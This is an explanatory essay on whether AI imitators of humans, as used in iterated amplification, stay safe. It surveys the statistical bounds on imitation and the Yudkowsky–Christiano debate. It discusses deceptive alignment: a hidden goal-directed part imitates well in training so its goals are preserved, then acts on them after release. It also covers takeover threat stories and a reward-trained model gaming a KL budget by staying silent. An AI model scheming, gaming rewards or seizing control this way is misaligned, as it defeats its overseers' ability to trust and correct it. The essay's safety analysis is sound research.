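In December 2018, Wei Dai warned AI researchers not to start by assuming that humans are safe and then try to prove by induction that more and more powerful systems are safe too. Machine learning systems often go wrong on inputs unlike their training data, including inputs designed to fool them, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be any different. Evolution and experience have prepared people for a limited range of situations, and he suspected that people behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define set of situations and often behave badly outside it.

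In one of Dai's examples, you discover that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. May you switch it off? Does it matter whether you save the game first, if you never plan to resume it? If the computer is running two identical copies, may you switch off one? Human instincts developed without any such cases. Dai adds that leaving everything running isn't automatically the safe choice, because it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

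An AI that is trying to help could push people into these situations. While looking for what H would most like, it might find a more powerful version of video game addiction, or produce a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. An AI working for someone else might do so on purpose. Dai thinks attackers have an advantage because they can easily measure whether a person has changed their mind, whereas a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

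One commenter asked how a person's values could be wrong when those values are supposed to be the standard. Even if H's values can't be wrong, a chain of models can go wrong, because H might give an answer under pressure that H would reject after careful thought, and that answer would still go into the training set.

Another researcher thought people are better protected than image classifiers because they can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is strange. Such reasoning has worked well in environments very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that reasoning and intuition can check each other, but said both are sometimes wrong in the same direction. Cults and Nazism show how far people can lead others, and he doubted that these defences would hold against a much stronger persuader.

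Christiano accepts that people behave badly on some inputs, and describes his disagreement with Dai as a mild one about how important and solvable the various problems are. He separates the people who help train the chain from the people who later use it. Developers can train the first group to make fewer mistakes, and can use their judgments in ways that tolerate the remaining mistakes, but they can't replace the users with better ones. Users need AI systems that are good at helping them work out what they really want, and a better understanding of what corrupts people's judgment.

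Dai himself suggested changing the person's surroundings. An AI could ultimately answer to idealized humans, such as people simulated in detail on a computer and living in a familiar, supportive virtual environment with good company and no manipulators. He thought running these simulations would take too much computing power, so the AI would learn from real people in the meantime. One objection was that people who live so comfortably may be poor judges of circumstances they have never faced. One reply was that they could choose to go through any experience they thought would improve their judgment.

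The value of an exact copy therefore depends on where developers put it. Let $h(s)$ be the probability that H does serious harm in situation s, and $w(s)$ the share of all situations that are like s. The risk per decision is

$$R = \sum_s w(s)\,h(s)$$

An exact copy has the same $h$ as H, but using it in a chain changes $w$. Suppose H does serious harm once in a million ordinary situations and once in a hundred very strange ones. If only one situation in a million is very strange, as might be true of H's normal life, the risk is about one in a million per situation. If one in ten is very strange, the risk is about one in a thousand, even with a perfect copy. Developers could reduce the risk by giving the copies only ordinary questions, but iterated amplification is meant to answer unusual ones.

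## How close must an inexact imitation be?

Nobody expects to build an exact copy of H, so the case for trusting A0 depends on how quickly the advantages of an exact copy disappear as the copy gets worse. Yudkowsky raises this in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. He thinks it depends on what "close" means, and he considers three cases:

- The copy's output is numerically close to the original's. Yudkowsky expects the protection to vanish quickly if a clever adversary chooses where the small differences go. Changing one character in a long program barely alters the file, but it can switch off a safety check.
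- The copy behaves exactly like Christiano, only 5 IQ points duller. If people knew for certain that this was the only difference, Yudkowsky would call the guarantee pretty good. A slightly duller Christiano still wouldn't hide a phone transmitter in a program for solving Rubik's Cubes.
- A human judge can't tell the copy from a person. In this case he thinks the protection is gone, because the copy could do any kind of harm that a human can't detect.

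An inexact imitation is reassuring if it is only less intelligent than the human it copies, but training controls how much the imitation differs from the human, not the kind of difference. No one knows how to write a training loss whose remaining errors would only make the imitation less intelligent.

### Copies of copies

Yudkowsky writes D for the degree of imperfection a scheme allows, and calls a copy with that much imperfection a D-imitation. A DD-imitation is a D-imitation of an amplified system made up of D-imitations. A0 is a D-imitation of H, and A1 is roughly a DD-imitation. He would start to take a practical interest in the scheme if developers could build both kinds of imitation in time, both robustly preserved the person's goodness, together they were capable enough to matter, and there were some way to trust the AI doing the imitating.

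Christiano replied that his argument depends on avoiding harmful optimization, not on exact imitation. He expects imperfect imitations to "mess up all over the place", perhaps so badly that the system isn't competent, and amplification would then have to deal with that. But he wants to design the system so that it remains aligned even if the imitations are much less capable. For example, an A0 that estimates heating bills badly, but too high as often as too low, gives the family poor advice about flats without working against them.

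This reply is reasonable as a goal, but it relies mostly on Christiano's two other tools, the smarter overseer and the search for situations where a model might do harm, and little on how closely the model imitates H. Without those tools, someone would have to show from the imitation alone that its errors are harmless, and the usual measures of imitation are poor evidence of that.

### What an average can hide

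Write $p(y)$ for the probability that H gives answer y to some question, and $q(y)$ for the probability that A0 does. **Total variation distance** is half the sum of the differences between them:

$$d_{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |p(y)-q(y)|$$

The total variation distance between p and q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of answers. If the distance is 0.01 and H never gives an answer from some harmful set, A0 does so at most 1 percent of the time. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) use a related fact in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. If behaviour is scored from 0 to 1 by any rule, replacing the expert with a model can lower the average score by at most the total variation distance between them.

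A bound on total variation distance is a good guarantee when the worst outcome is minor. It is weaker for catastrophes, because it limits the absolute change in a probability but not the relative change. If H would do something terrible once in a billion answers, a copy within a total variation distance of one in a million could do it about a thousand times as often.

**KL divergence** compares the two probabilities as a ratio:

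$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The order of p and q matters. KL(p‖q) averages over H's answers. It becomes infinite if A0 gives zero probability to an answer H sometimes gives, but it barely changes when A0 sometimes gives an answer H never would. KL(q‖p) averages over A0's answers and becomes infinite if A0 ever gives an answer H never would. Standard training, which raises the probability a model assigns to recorded human answers, controls KL(p‖q), but controlling KL(q‖p) would be better for safety.

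Suppose A0 copies H perfectly except that it puts a small probability e on answers H would never give. Then $q(y) = (1-e)\,p(y)$ for every answer H might give, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{1}{1-e} = -\ln(1-e) \approx e$$

If e is one in a million, A0's training loss is about a millionth of a nat above the best possible. No realistic test of average loss would detect this gap. If the loss varies by about 30 nats from one answer to the next, an average over 10,000 test answers is uncertain by about 0.3 nats, which is 300,000 times the gap. We also don't know what loss a perfect copy would have, because H's own answers vary.

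Reading A0's answers would be a more direct test, but a sample of 10,000 has only about a 1 percent chance of including a bad one, and the reader would have to recognise it. A large tree of helpers could easily produce ten million answers, about ten of them bad.

A bound on the ratio of probabilities does protect against rare harm. Suppose that for some constant c,

$$q(y) \le c\,p(y) \quad\text{for every } y$$

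The same inequality then holds for any set of answers. With c = 2, if H gives a certain kind of answer once in a billion times, A0 gives it at most twice in a billion, and A0 never gives an answer that H never gives. But no finite number of samples can establish such a bound, because it has to hold even for answers H almost never gives, so it has to come from how developers build the model.

The theory of imitation also uses the reverse ratio bound. For some of their results, Rohatgi and colleagues assume that $p(y) \le W q(y)$, so A0 gives each of H's answers at least 1/W as often as H does. This keeps A0 from losing H's good answers but lets it add any number of bad ones. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) studies a related property called coverage, which is roughly whether a model gives good answers enough probability that someone can find one by sampling many answers and picking the best.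 In one of its experiments, a model had good coverage despite a large KL divergence. Average loss can therefore make a model look less able than it is, as well as safer.

### How many examples would be enough?

Yudkowsky tried to estimate how much human data is needed to catch a deliberately unfaithful predictor. He imagined a system that sends a quadrillion messages, where an attacker can use a billion of them to corrupt it. To give its fake messages some probability, the predictor has to take about 0.0001 percent away from all the others, which is the one-in-a-million case again. Each real human answer the developers check shifts the odds against the unfaithful predictor by a factor of only about 1.000001. It takes seven million answers to reach odds of 1,000 to 1, and about 14 million to deal with a million rival predictors, because some of them will be lucky.

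In Yudkowsky's version, each answer takes someone a day of thought, so 14 million answers would take 56,000 years at 250 working days a year. He wasn't sure of these figures. Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a small fixed number of samples per bad predictor would be enough.

A general theorem gives a number of the same size as Yudkowsky's. It uses the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between p and q:

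$$d^2(p,q) = \sum_y \left(\sqrt{p(y)}-\sqrt{q(y)}\right)^2$$

For an answer that H never gives, $p(y)$ is zero and the term is just $q(y)$. So the total probability that A0 puts on such answers can't exceed $d^2$. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use a standard result about how small $d^2$ becomes. If developers choose from N candidate models the one that gives the recorded answers the highest probability, and one of the candidates is exactly H, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

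$$d^2 \le \frac{2\ln(N/\delta)}{n}$$

where n is the number of demonstrations. With a million candidates and a 1 percent chance of failure, the right-hand side is about 37/n. Getting it down to one in a million takes 37 million demonstrations. A real neural network has vastly more than a million possible settings, though the logarithm helps: with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, the figure rises to about 4.6 billion.

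So data alone can remove rare harmful answers, but with a tradeoff. The theorem also assumes that A0's questions come from the same source as the demonstrations and that one of the candidates is exactly H, but neither assumption holds in a real chain.

### Long tasks

An answer about flats may take hundreds of steps, and each step changes the starting point for the next. Behaviour cloning means learning to predict an expert's recorded actions. The best-known warning about it comes from Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell. In 2010 they considered a task of T steps and an imitator that errs with probability ε per step in situations the expert would reach. When the imitator acts alone, its expected number of errors can be as high as T²ε.

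Suppose T is 100 and ε is one in 10,000. If mistakes had no consequences, A0 would average 0.01 mistakes per task. But in one task in 100, A0 makes a first mistake, perhaps misreading a rent. It is then in a situation H never got into, so it has no examples to follow and may get all the remaining steps wrong. The average can then approach one mistake per task. With 1,000 steps, A0 would average 0.1 mistakes per task if mistakes had no consequences, but the limit is 100 when they do. Ross and Bagnell showed that the bound is tight by constructing an environment with only three states.

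The usual remedy is to let the imitator act during training while the expert says what to do in the situations it reaches. This reduces the growth to roughly Tε if the expert could recover from a single bad step, but it requires a person to be available throughout training.

Foster and colleagues showed that cloning from recordings can often avoid the squared growth too, if developers use the standard logarithmic loss. Their proof asks for the chance that A0 and H disagree anywhere in a task. Up to the first disagreement, both are in the same situations, so this chance is the same whether H is acting and A0 is predicting, or the other way round. Nothing that happens after the first disagreement can raise it. If a whole task is worth at most R points, A0 therefore loses at most R times the chance of a disagreement. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the loss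 is at most

$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2N/\delta)}{n}$$

The length of the task, T, doesn't appear. If each step is worth up to one point, then R = T and the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T².

This result requires that H be among the candidates and that the number of candidates not multiply with each extra step. The second condition is reasonable for a language model, which uses the same weights at every step. The bound is worse for experts whose behaviour varies, as a person's does. When every step counts, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² again, and the paper proves that no method avoids this in general. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitators did no worse on longer tasks. However, the experts were trained programs, and the results for generating language were less clear.

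H also makes slips, such as typing errors and lapses of attention, which developers would rather not copy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies a learner that sees only a noisy version of the expert and tries to recover the clean one. If slips are much more frequent than one per task, the number of recordings the learner needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the clean expert never varies. The paper proves that this is unavoidable in the worst case. The reason may be that recordings without slips quickly become rare as tasks get longer. If H slips on 1 percent of steps, only about one in 23,000 tasks of 1,000 steps is free of slips, and only about one in 540 million tasks of 2,000 steps.

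### When no available model is H

All of these guarantees except Ross and Bagnell's assume that some setting of the network's parameters would reproduce the expert exactly. Researchers call this assumption realizability and its failure misspecification. No existing network contains an exact model of a human brain, so A0 is normally misspecified.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that when no available model matches the expert exactly, the error can again grow with the length of the task. Suppose the best available model has a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the expert, measured over whole answers. Training on the next token, the small piece of text a language model produces at each step, can result in a model whose squared distance is about Tε², where T is the number of tokens in an answer. If ε² is one in a million and answers are 10,000 tokens long, that squared distance is about one in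 a hundred.

For example, suppose developers can choose between two models. *Rare* matches H exactly except on one answer in a million, where every token is wrong. *Slight* is off by a small amount at every token. If answers are 10,000 tokens long and each wrong token adds 5 nats of loss, *Rare*'s average loss exceeds the minimum by 10,000 × 5 / 1,000,000 = 0.05 nats per answer. *Slight*'s may exceed it by only 0.04 nats, so training would select *Slight*, even though its squared Hellinger distance from H is about ten thousand times larger than *Rare*'s.

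This isn't obviously the wrong choice for iterated amplification. *Slight* could be something like Yudkowsky's duller Christiano, whereas *Rare* goes completely wrong, perhaps harmfully, once in a million answers. *Rare* is much closer to H under the statistical theory, but someone worried about catastrophe would first want to know what each model does when it's wrong.

Rohatgi and colleagues also asked whether a better algorithm could avoid the factor of T. An algorithm that compares candidates on whole answers can in principle, but it is impractical to run. Any method that adds up a separate loss for each token incurs the factor in some cases, although their proof uses an example where the best model's error is extremely small. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, they show that no fast algorithm can do much better for a simplified family of language models. One of their improvements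 uses the expert's exact probabilities. A model can supply these when it acts as the teacher, but H can't, so this improvement would help later distillation steps more than the first.

More data doesn't fix misspecification, where the learner is unable to copy the expert everywhere. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* that such a learner has to make some mistakes, and that recordings of the expert don't show which ones are serious. They imagine a humanoid robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but can't get there. Copying the expert's best moves doesn't help this robot, so it should learn from situations that it can reach by itself. Their experiments on simulated control tasks support this.

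The hope that an inexact copy will act like a slightly duller H has the same problem. Suppose H works out a mortgage in one long mental calculation. A slightly duller person would know their limits and use a calculator. A model that copies H step by step may instead start the same calculation and get lost halfway. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues fix this by letting the learner practise against a learned reward, but this brings back reinforcement learning and some of the dangers that imitation was supposed to avoid.

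Another option is to let the learner stop. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) analyses imitators that can halt partway through a task when conditions differ from those in training. If the expert isn't among the candidates, the guarantees weaken gradually. They then depend on the chance that the best candidate departs from the expert at any point, taking the larger of the values for the training conditions and the new ones. Developers can estimate the training value from their recordings, but to estimate the other they would need to know what the expert would have done in the new conditions.

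### An imitator that asks

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that asks the human when it is unsure. It comes close to providing the ratio bound. At each step it does the following:

1. It keeps a set of models of H that are still plausible, given what H has done so far.
2. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models assigns.
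3. It acts with those probabilities, and uses whatever probability is left over to hand the decision to H.

Suppose two models of H remain plausible. One assigns probability 0.7 to H recommending the first flat and 0.3 to the second. The other assigns 0.6 to the first flat, 0.3 to the second, and 0.1 to H sending the family to a favoured letting agency. The imitator recommends the first flat with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.3, and asks H with the remaining probability of 0.1. It never mentions the agency on its own.

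If the true model of H is in the plausible set, the imitator is never more likely to take an action by itself than H would be to take it. Counting the times when the imitator asks H to decide, which happens with probability θ, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as under H. These factors multiply over many steps, so the guarantee is weaker for a whole lifetime than for one step. Under the theorems, the imitator asks less and less often, its behaviour converges on H's, and events that would be extremely unlikely with H in charge stay unlikely. But the bound on these events shrinks slowly, so making an event a thousand times rarer under H lowers the imitator's bound by far less than a factor of a thousand.

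The paper tests the design on an imaginary travel agency with three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. There are about half a million possible models of the person who advises them. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4 percent of requests, and no client left. These results are far better than the theory guarantees. If all the models start out equally likely, the theorem's limit on a related measure of asking is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

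The guarantees assume that the true H is one of the models, that the world responds the same way whoever acts, and that the designers set the threshold for "plausible" low enough. If H starts with a weight of one in a million, the threshold has to be about one in 100 million to keep the risk of ever discarding the true model under 1 percent. The first assumption is often unrealistic, as the paper acknowledges. The general version needs far too much computation to run, and H must remain on call, which would be awkward with a thousand fast copies at work.

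### Staying close to a copy

In their paper on penalising a reward-trained model for moving away from a trusted imitator, Cohen and colleagues point out that KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, as ordinary distances do. A new model can be close to A0, and A0 close to H, while the new model is infinitely far from H. In the one-in-a-million example, the penalty is zero if the new model equals A0, even though both sometimes do what H never would.

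Reward training can make this much worse. Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of H's behaviour and favours shorter ones. For each explanation, there is another that agrees with it until some new event happens and then switches to maximising the reward. Both fit H's past behaviour equally well, so if the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the imitator gives the second explanation about a millionth of the weight of the first. A reward-trained model can then adopt the switched behaviour for a total penalty of at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats. More examples of H's behaviour hardly help, because simple new events keep occurring.

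Limiting total variation distance instead would be worse. A limit of 1 percent lets the model move 1 percent of its probability to whichever actions earn the most reward, even if H would never take them. A limit on KL divergence from H's own behavior would at least rule out actions that H would never take.

Cohen and colleagues also tried this with a real language model, Mixtral. A copy of Mixtral trained by reinforcement learning played a teacher, and the starting model played the student. The teacher earned more reward when the student's replies sounded happier. With a budget of 20 nats for a whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so mutual silence was a safe way to earn reward. The first few silences used most of the budget, and continuing the pattern used almost none.

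Another model compared conversations and preferred the original teacher about 89 percent of the time. It still preferred the original about 85 percent of the time when the budget was only 10 nats, which corresponds to behaviour the original model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. The authors doubt that one real teacher in 22,000 would keep silent like this, so the trained model was probably further from people than from the model that imitated them. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as common even though the average penalty per token was lower, and the authors conclude that developers should watch the total penalty.

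The experiment confirms only part of the theory, because Mixtral isn't an ideal reasoner and silence was easy to find as well as well rewarded. Cohen and colleagues propose to measure the penalty relative to the cautious imitator that asks for help. As long as the true model of H stays in its plausible set, that imitator never gives an action a higher probability than H does, so any model within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of H. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and when no model fits within the budget, as sometimes happens, the system has to stop and ask.

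## Can a model trained to imitate a person have abilities the person lacks?

Every measure of how well A0 imitates H compares their answers, but two systems can give the same answers and have very different abilities. A concert pianist can play a beginner's piece with a beginner's mistakes, and someone who hears only that performance won't learn that the pianist can play anything harder.

Researchers usually treat the expert's skill as the upper limit for the learner. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the learner as not generally intended to outperform the expert. That is a fair description of the training's aim, but the training may produce something else. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* distinguishes the task that shapes a language model from what the model is. Being trained to predict the next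 token doesn't make language models only predictors, just as people aren't only predictors even though their brains predict what they will sense next.

### Imitating a calculator

In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky argues that copying someone exactly takes more ability than beating them. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because that would take the calculator's abilities as well as the person's own. He also thinks it would be easier to build a Go program that beats Shuusaku, a nineteenth-century master, than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from Shuusaku's. An AI system that could pass for human under the strictest test would probably have to be smarter than anyone on Earth.

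If so, the danger comes before the first step of iterated amplification. To get an exact A0, developers need a learner that can search through possibilities as complex as whole human brains, and Yudkowsky sees no way for such a learner not to be a superintelligence. Amplification and distillation can't make this learner safe, because they begin only after it has produced A0. He would keep the learner in extreme isolation and train it only on fixed examples, without letting it choose questions to ask people. He also expects that others could build dangerous AI well before anyone could build a learner this good.

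Lowering the fidelity helps less than one might hope. Suppose developers want to imitate people with an IQ of 90 thinking for one day, and the copies must stay decent inside a strange bureaucracy of other copies. Yudkowsky thinks even this requires an AI that can reason about whole systems roughly like those people, and that such an AI could also do powerful engineering.

The calculator analogy is incomplete, though, because the person imitating the calculator already had their extra abilities before they started. A second calculator could imitate the first perfectly without having any extra abilities. So the argument depends on how general a learner must be before it can find a good copy of H, and we can't learn that from the analogy.

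### Predicting an error and making one

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives a later form of the argument that fits language models better. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The person who made the list picked 101 and 103, multiplied them and wrote 10,403. A model reading from left to right sees 10,403 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. With large enough primes, nobody knows a practical way to factor the product, though writing the list would still be easy.

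A predictor also has to work out which mistakes a person will make, while the person makes them without having to predict them. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows you well enough to play you, errors included, without necessarily being as error-prone herself.

The size of the incentive is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose H slips on 1 percent of sums. A model that knows this rate, but can't tell which sums H will get wrong, has an average loss from that uncertainty of

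$$-(0.01\ln 0.01 + 0.99\ln 0.99) \approx 0.056 \text{ nats per sum}$$

This model makes slips as often as H does, and its output might look perfectly human. Training still rewards it for learning when H gets tired or which digits H mixes up, until it has eliminated the 0.056 nats. To do that, it has to compute the right answer and encode more information about H's habits than H has.

Commenters objected to how the post draws conclusions about the trained model from its training task. One pointed out that training a system to predict doesn't make it only a predictor. Another disputed the claim that the task is "harder than being an actual human", because the claim compares a task with a level of performance. People also face tasks they never master, and predicting text about as well as a person could is clearly easier than predicting it perfectly. Yudkowsky endorsed a milder reading, that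 training doesn't guarantee a model will stop at human ability. That seems right, but it describes only an incentive, and a real model may never find the regularities that training would reward.

One of his examples applies directly to A0. People spend hours on some of the text they publish, but a language model has to predict each token in one pass through a limited number of layers. Similarly, A0 has to give in seconds an answer that took H an hour. It can do this only by finding shortcuts, and a shortcut that works for the questions H answered may also work for questions H could never answer.

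### Starting with something weak

Christiano agrees that exact imitation would take an extremely capable learner, but he plans to start with weaker agents "who aren't internally doing problematic optimization". In a 2017 online exchange with Yudkowsky, he described the first model as subhuman and similar to the AI of the time. He said that anyone who thought the first step was already fatal should be willing to say which existing systems nobody could align.

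He also expected intelligence to rise gradually. Before anyone builds an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199, so the gap between the smartest trusted system and the next model stays small. Yudkowsky doubted that this chain of systems could start at a low enough level of intelligence. In a later comment, he wrote that a person with an IQ of 100 couldn't build an aligned person with an IQ of 140, even in a thousand years. The first agent therefore has to be very smart to make aligned successors, and he doesn't think ordinary training can make such a smart agent safe.

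Christiano once suggested a way to use learners that nobody trusts. Developers would train a million varied predictors, hoping that at least one had no goal except to predict faithfully. Wherever the predictors disagreed, a real person would supply the answer, and the developers would discard the predictors that got it wrong. Yudkowsky objected that this would take a million times as many resources. Christiano agreed that such an increase would make the approach unworkable, and he later became pessimistic about a more efficient version that would represent all the predictors inside one model. He now puts more hope in verifying models and understanding how they work.

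The weakest point in his answer is the requirement that A0 be limited enough to be safe but still good enough to help H. This was easier to imagine when the only available models were poor at most things. Developers who start from a large pretrained language model get a broad learner even if they don't want one, and they can't conclude from its weak answers that it is free of harmful internal optimization.

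### Could an imitator contain something with its own aims?

Natural selection favoured whatever left the most descendants, and it produced people who want many other things. Yudkowsky expects training to do something similar, so that a model powerful enough to predict people would contain an optimizer with goals that nobody chose. One reply below *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* is that evolution involved no attempt to prevent this. Developers can create situations in which the intended goal and its rivals lead to different behaviour, and they can use a system almost as smart as the model to guide its training.

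Cohen and Hutter, whose main argument is that a good imitator won't do something so unlike a human as wiping out humanity, examine six specific stories about how one might. Four of them are:

- **Attention Director**, from Yudkowsky. Good prediction requires choosing what to think about, and the part of the model that chooses seizes resources in order to predict better.
- **Cartesian Demon**, from Christiano. The model takes seriously the idea that distant intelligent beings are broadcasting its data, which would let them influence our world with well-timed false predictions.
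- **Simplicity of Optimality**, from David Krueger. "Do this as well as possible" is a simpler pattern than "do this as a human would", so the model learns the simpler one.
- **Character Destiny**, from the writer Gwern Branwen. The model comes to treat its own past outputs as the origin story of a hostile superintelligence, and continues the story.

The **Rational Subroutine** argument bears most directly on hidden abilities. It is based on a remark that Yudkowsky made in 2023:

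1. If a model can simulate a person working out how to reach a goal, the ability to do such planning exists somewhere inside the model.
2. The planning part will probably find that gaining control over people is the best way to reach its goals, and will do so.

Cohen and Hutter reply that these steps use "planning" in different senses. To predict people, a model needs the fairly good, slightly lazy planning that people ordinarily do, not the kind that would seize every available resource.

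They also argue that making a plan is different from carrying it out. A planning routine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a description of what each action does. Suppose the model simulates someone planning to manufacture computers by sending emails and paying from a bank account. The routine produces a list of keystrokes, which stays in the computer's memory, and nobody sends the emails or moves the money. The routine could act through its own output only if its list of possible actions consisted of writing values into that memory, and simulating a person wouldn't require such a list.

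This reply answers the second step well but doesn't refute the first. The model may well contain a planner that its ordinary answers don't reveal, and its safety then depends on nobody giving that planner a goal and carrying out its plans.

The **Deceptive Alignment** argument adapts the work of Evan Hubinger and colleagues to imitators. It runs as follows, where a network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts:

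1. One network that fits the recordings simply simulates people.
2. Another contains a goal-directed part that controls the output.
3. This part believes that it runs on a computer on Earth, that training changes its parameters, and that its later outputs will affect the world.
4. During training, it therefore imitates people well, so that training will leave its goals alone.
5. After release, it acts on those goals.
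6. Both networks fit the recordings equally well, so the data can't rule out the dangerous one.

Cohen and Hutter first dispute the beliefs in step 3. They argue that such a part would exist only because it helped the network predict people, which requires knowing only how its choices affect the current prediction. It has never observed its choices affecting anything later. Even if a good predictor must understand Earth, including computers, they say a model of Earth doesn't specify what would happen if the part chose differently. Connecting its possible choices to the outside world takes extra machinery, which training doesn't reward it for building.

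Cohen and Hutter also doubt that the hidden, goal-directed part of the network could survive training. Another part has to predict what a human would do, and during training the goal-directed part only lets that prediction through, which they consider a trivial job. Training should therefore turn the goal-directed part into a constant "yes", or reuse its parameters for something that improves predictions. If the two parts share parameters, the scheming should still fade, just as a network that has learned to recognise pictures and music will lose its skill at music if it then trains only on pictures.

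This second reply is weaker because it depends on the network's design. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that shared parameters complicate it and that it is "not a knockdown argument". Training may also be slow to erase a part of the network that barely affects the loss. Their point about beliefs seems less secure for language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about how developers train and release such models, so little extra machinery might be needed.

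The weakest part of the case for a hijack is the claim that it is likely, rather than just possible. Hubinger and colleagues say only that gradient-based training might produce the deceptive network, and their examples concern reinforcement learners. Christiano thinks his own Cartesian Demon argument may be correct for the systems people will actually build. These limits don't make the danger negligible, but the arguments provide no way to estimate it.

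### Copies that beat their teachers

Researchers have better evidence for a more modest claim, that imitators can outperform the people they learn from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models, with 50 million parameters each, on the written moves of human chess games from a Lichess database of about a billion games. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on those by players rated up to 1300, and a third on those by players rated up to 1500. The models were never given the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

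To rate each model, the researchers had it play 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass the players it learned from.

The gain came from how the researchers sampled the moves. **Temperature** is a setting that controls how much a model favours its most probable outputs. At 1, the model samples from the probabilities it has learned, and near 0 it nearly always picks the most probable output. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their simplified setting a perfect imitator can't win at temperature 1. If it learns from k experts equally often, its average score R is the average of theirs:

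$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

Suppose that three players each find the best move 40 percent of the time and otherwise play a favourite blunder, which is different for each player. The model learns to give the best move a probability of 40 percent and each blunder 20 percent. At temperature 1, it plays the best move 40 percent of the time, like the players. At a temperature near 0, it always plays the best move, as if the players had voted.

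If all three favoured the same blunder, that move would have 60 percent, and the low-temperature model would always play it. So this kind of voting removes scattered mistakes but makes shared ones more frequent.

The chess results fit this account. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice from about 23 to 30 percent for the model trained on the weakest players. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only 2 percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions. Zhang and colleagues also found that the stronger players' moves varied less, which may be why the third model had little to gain. They stress that removing errors isn't evidence of new abstract reasoning.

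Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for gains that don't come from voting. They invented a world of people and places, gave simulated experts different knowledge of it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. When 100 experts each had only 20 percent of the facts right but made independent errors, voting still raised the model's accuracy above 80 percent. In another experiment, each expert knew as little as 1 percent of the facts but tended to write about those. With enough experts, the model answered almost everything correctly, because it had learned each subject mainly from experts who knew it.

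The hardest test used questions that no expert in the training data could answer. One expert might know who designed a certain building, and another where that designer was born, but nobody knew both. The model answered 34 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple method that exploits patterns in the data. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised its score to over 60 percent. These are toy facts, and Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

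An A0 trained only on H would improve on H mostly by making fewer random slips. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can do this even with a single expert, if the expert's errors are purely random. A0 would still have H's bias towards one letting agency, and sampling at low temperature could make it worse. An A0 built on a pretrained language model may also have knowledge from millions of other writers, even if further training teaches it to answer as H would. Some of that knowledge could stay in the network without appearing in its ordinary answers.

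### Answers worked out in advance

Wyeth later came to doubt his own proposal because pretraining can be another source of hidden ability. In his gamble on ten hidden digits, the principal can act on five winning digits only if the other five are too hard for the adviser to compute. Developers might try to guarantee this by limiting the adviser's computing time. Wyeth now thinks this is very hard to do with a language model, because pretraining can store the results of a massive amount of calculation along with ordinary knowledge.

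A lookup table could let an adviser find digits that it seems to have too little time to find. Suppose that finding a digit means searching through a trillion possibilities, which takes up to 17 minutes at a billion per second. If someone has already done the calculations and sorted the results, an adviser with only one second can find the right entry in about 40 comparisons. The adviser could then know all ten digits and hide the bad ones.

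Developers can defeat a simple table of stored answers by choosing a fresh puzzle from a set too large to store. Ordinary advice is harder to protect because nobody knows which calculations about property prices or human persuasion a network has in effect already done, or how far it can reuse them on a new question. Wyeth thinks a proper answer would need a strong theory of how learning in advance affects what a system can do later. He still considers the proposal useful as a simpler problem on which theorists might make progress.

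### How amplification brings a hidden ability into use

In the usual picture of the chain, A0 stands for one hour of H's thought and A1 for five. This count no longer holds if A0 has a hidden ability that H lacks, and H may start to rely on that ability without noticing. Suppose H tries several ways of wording the sub-question about what the family would come to regret. One wording produces unusually perceptive answers, so H keeps using it. It may work because A0 can predict people in ways H can't. The developers record the resulting advice and train A1 to reproduce it, though the only choice anyone made was to use the wording that worked best.

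This would often do no harm, and a version of H that makes fewer arithmetic mistakes would be welcome. But the ability to predict what a family will regret is close to the ability to steer its decision. H's good record is no evidence of how H would use that ability, because H never had it.

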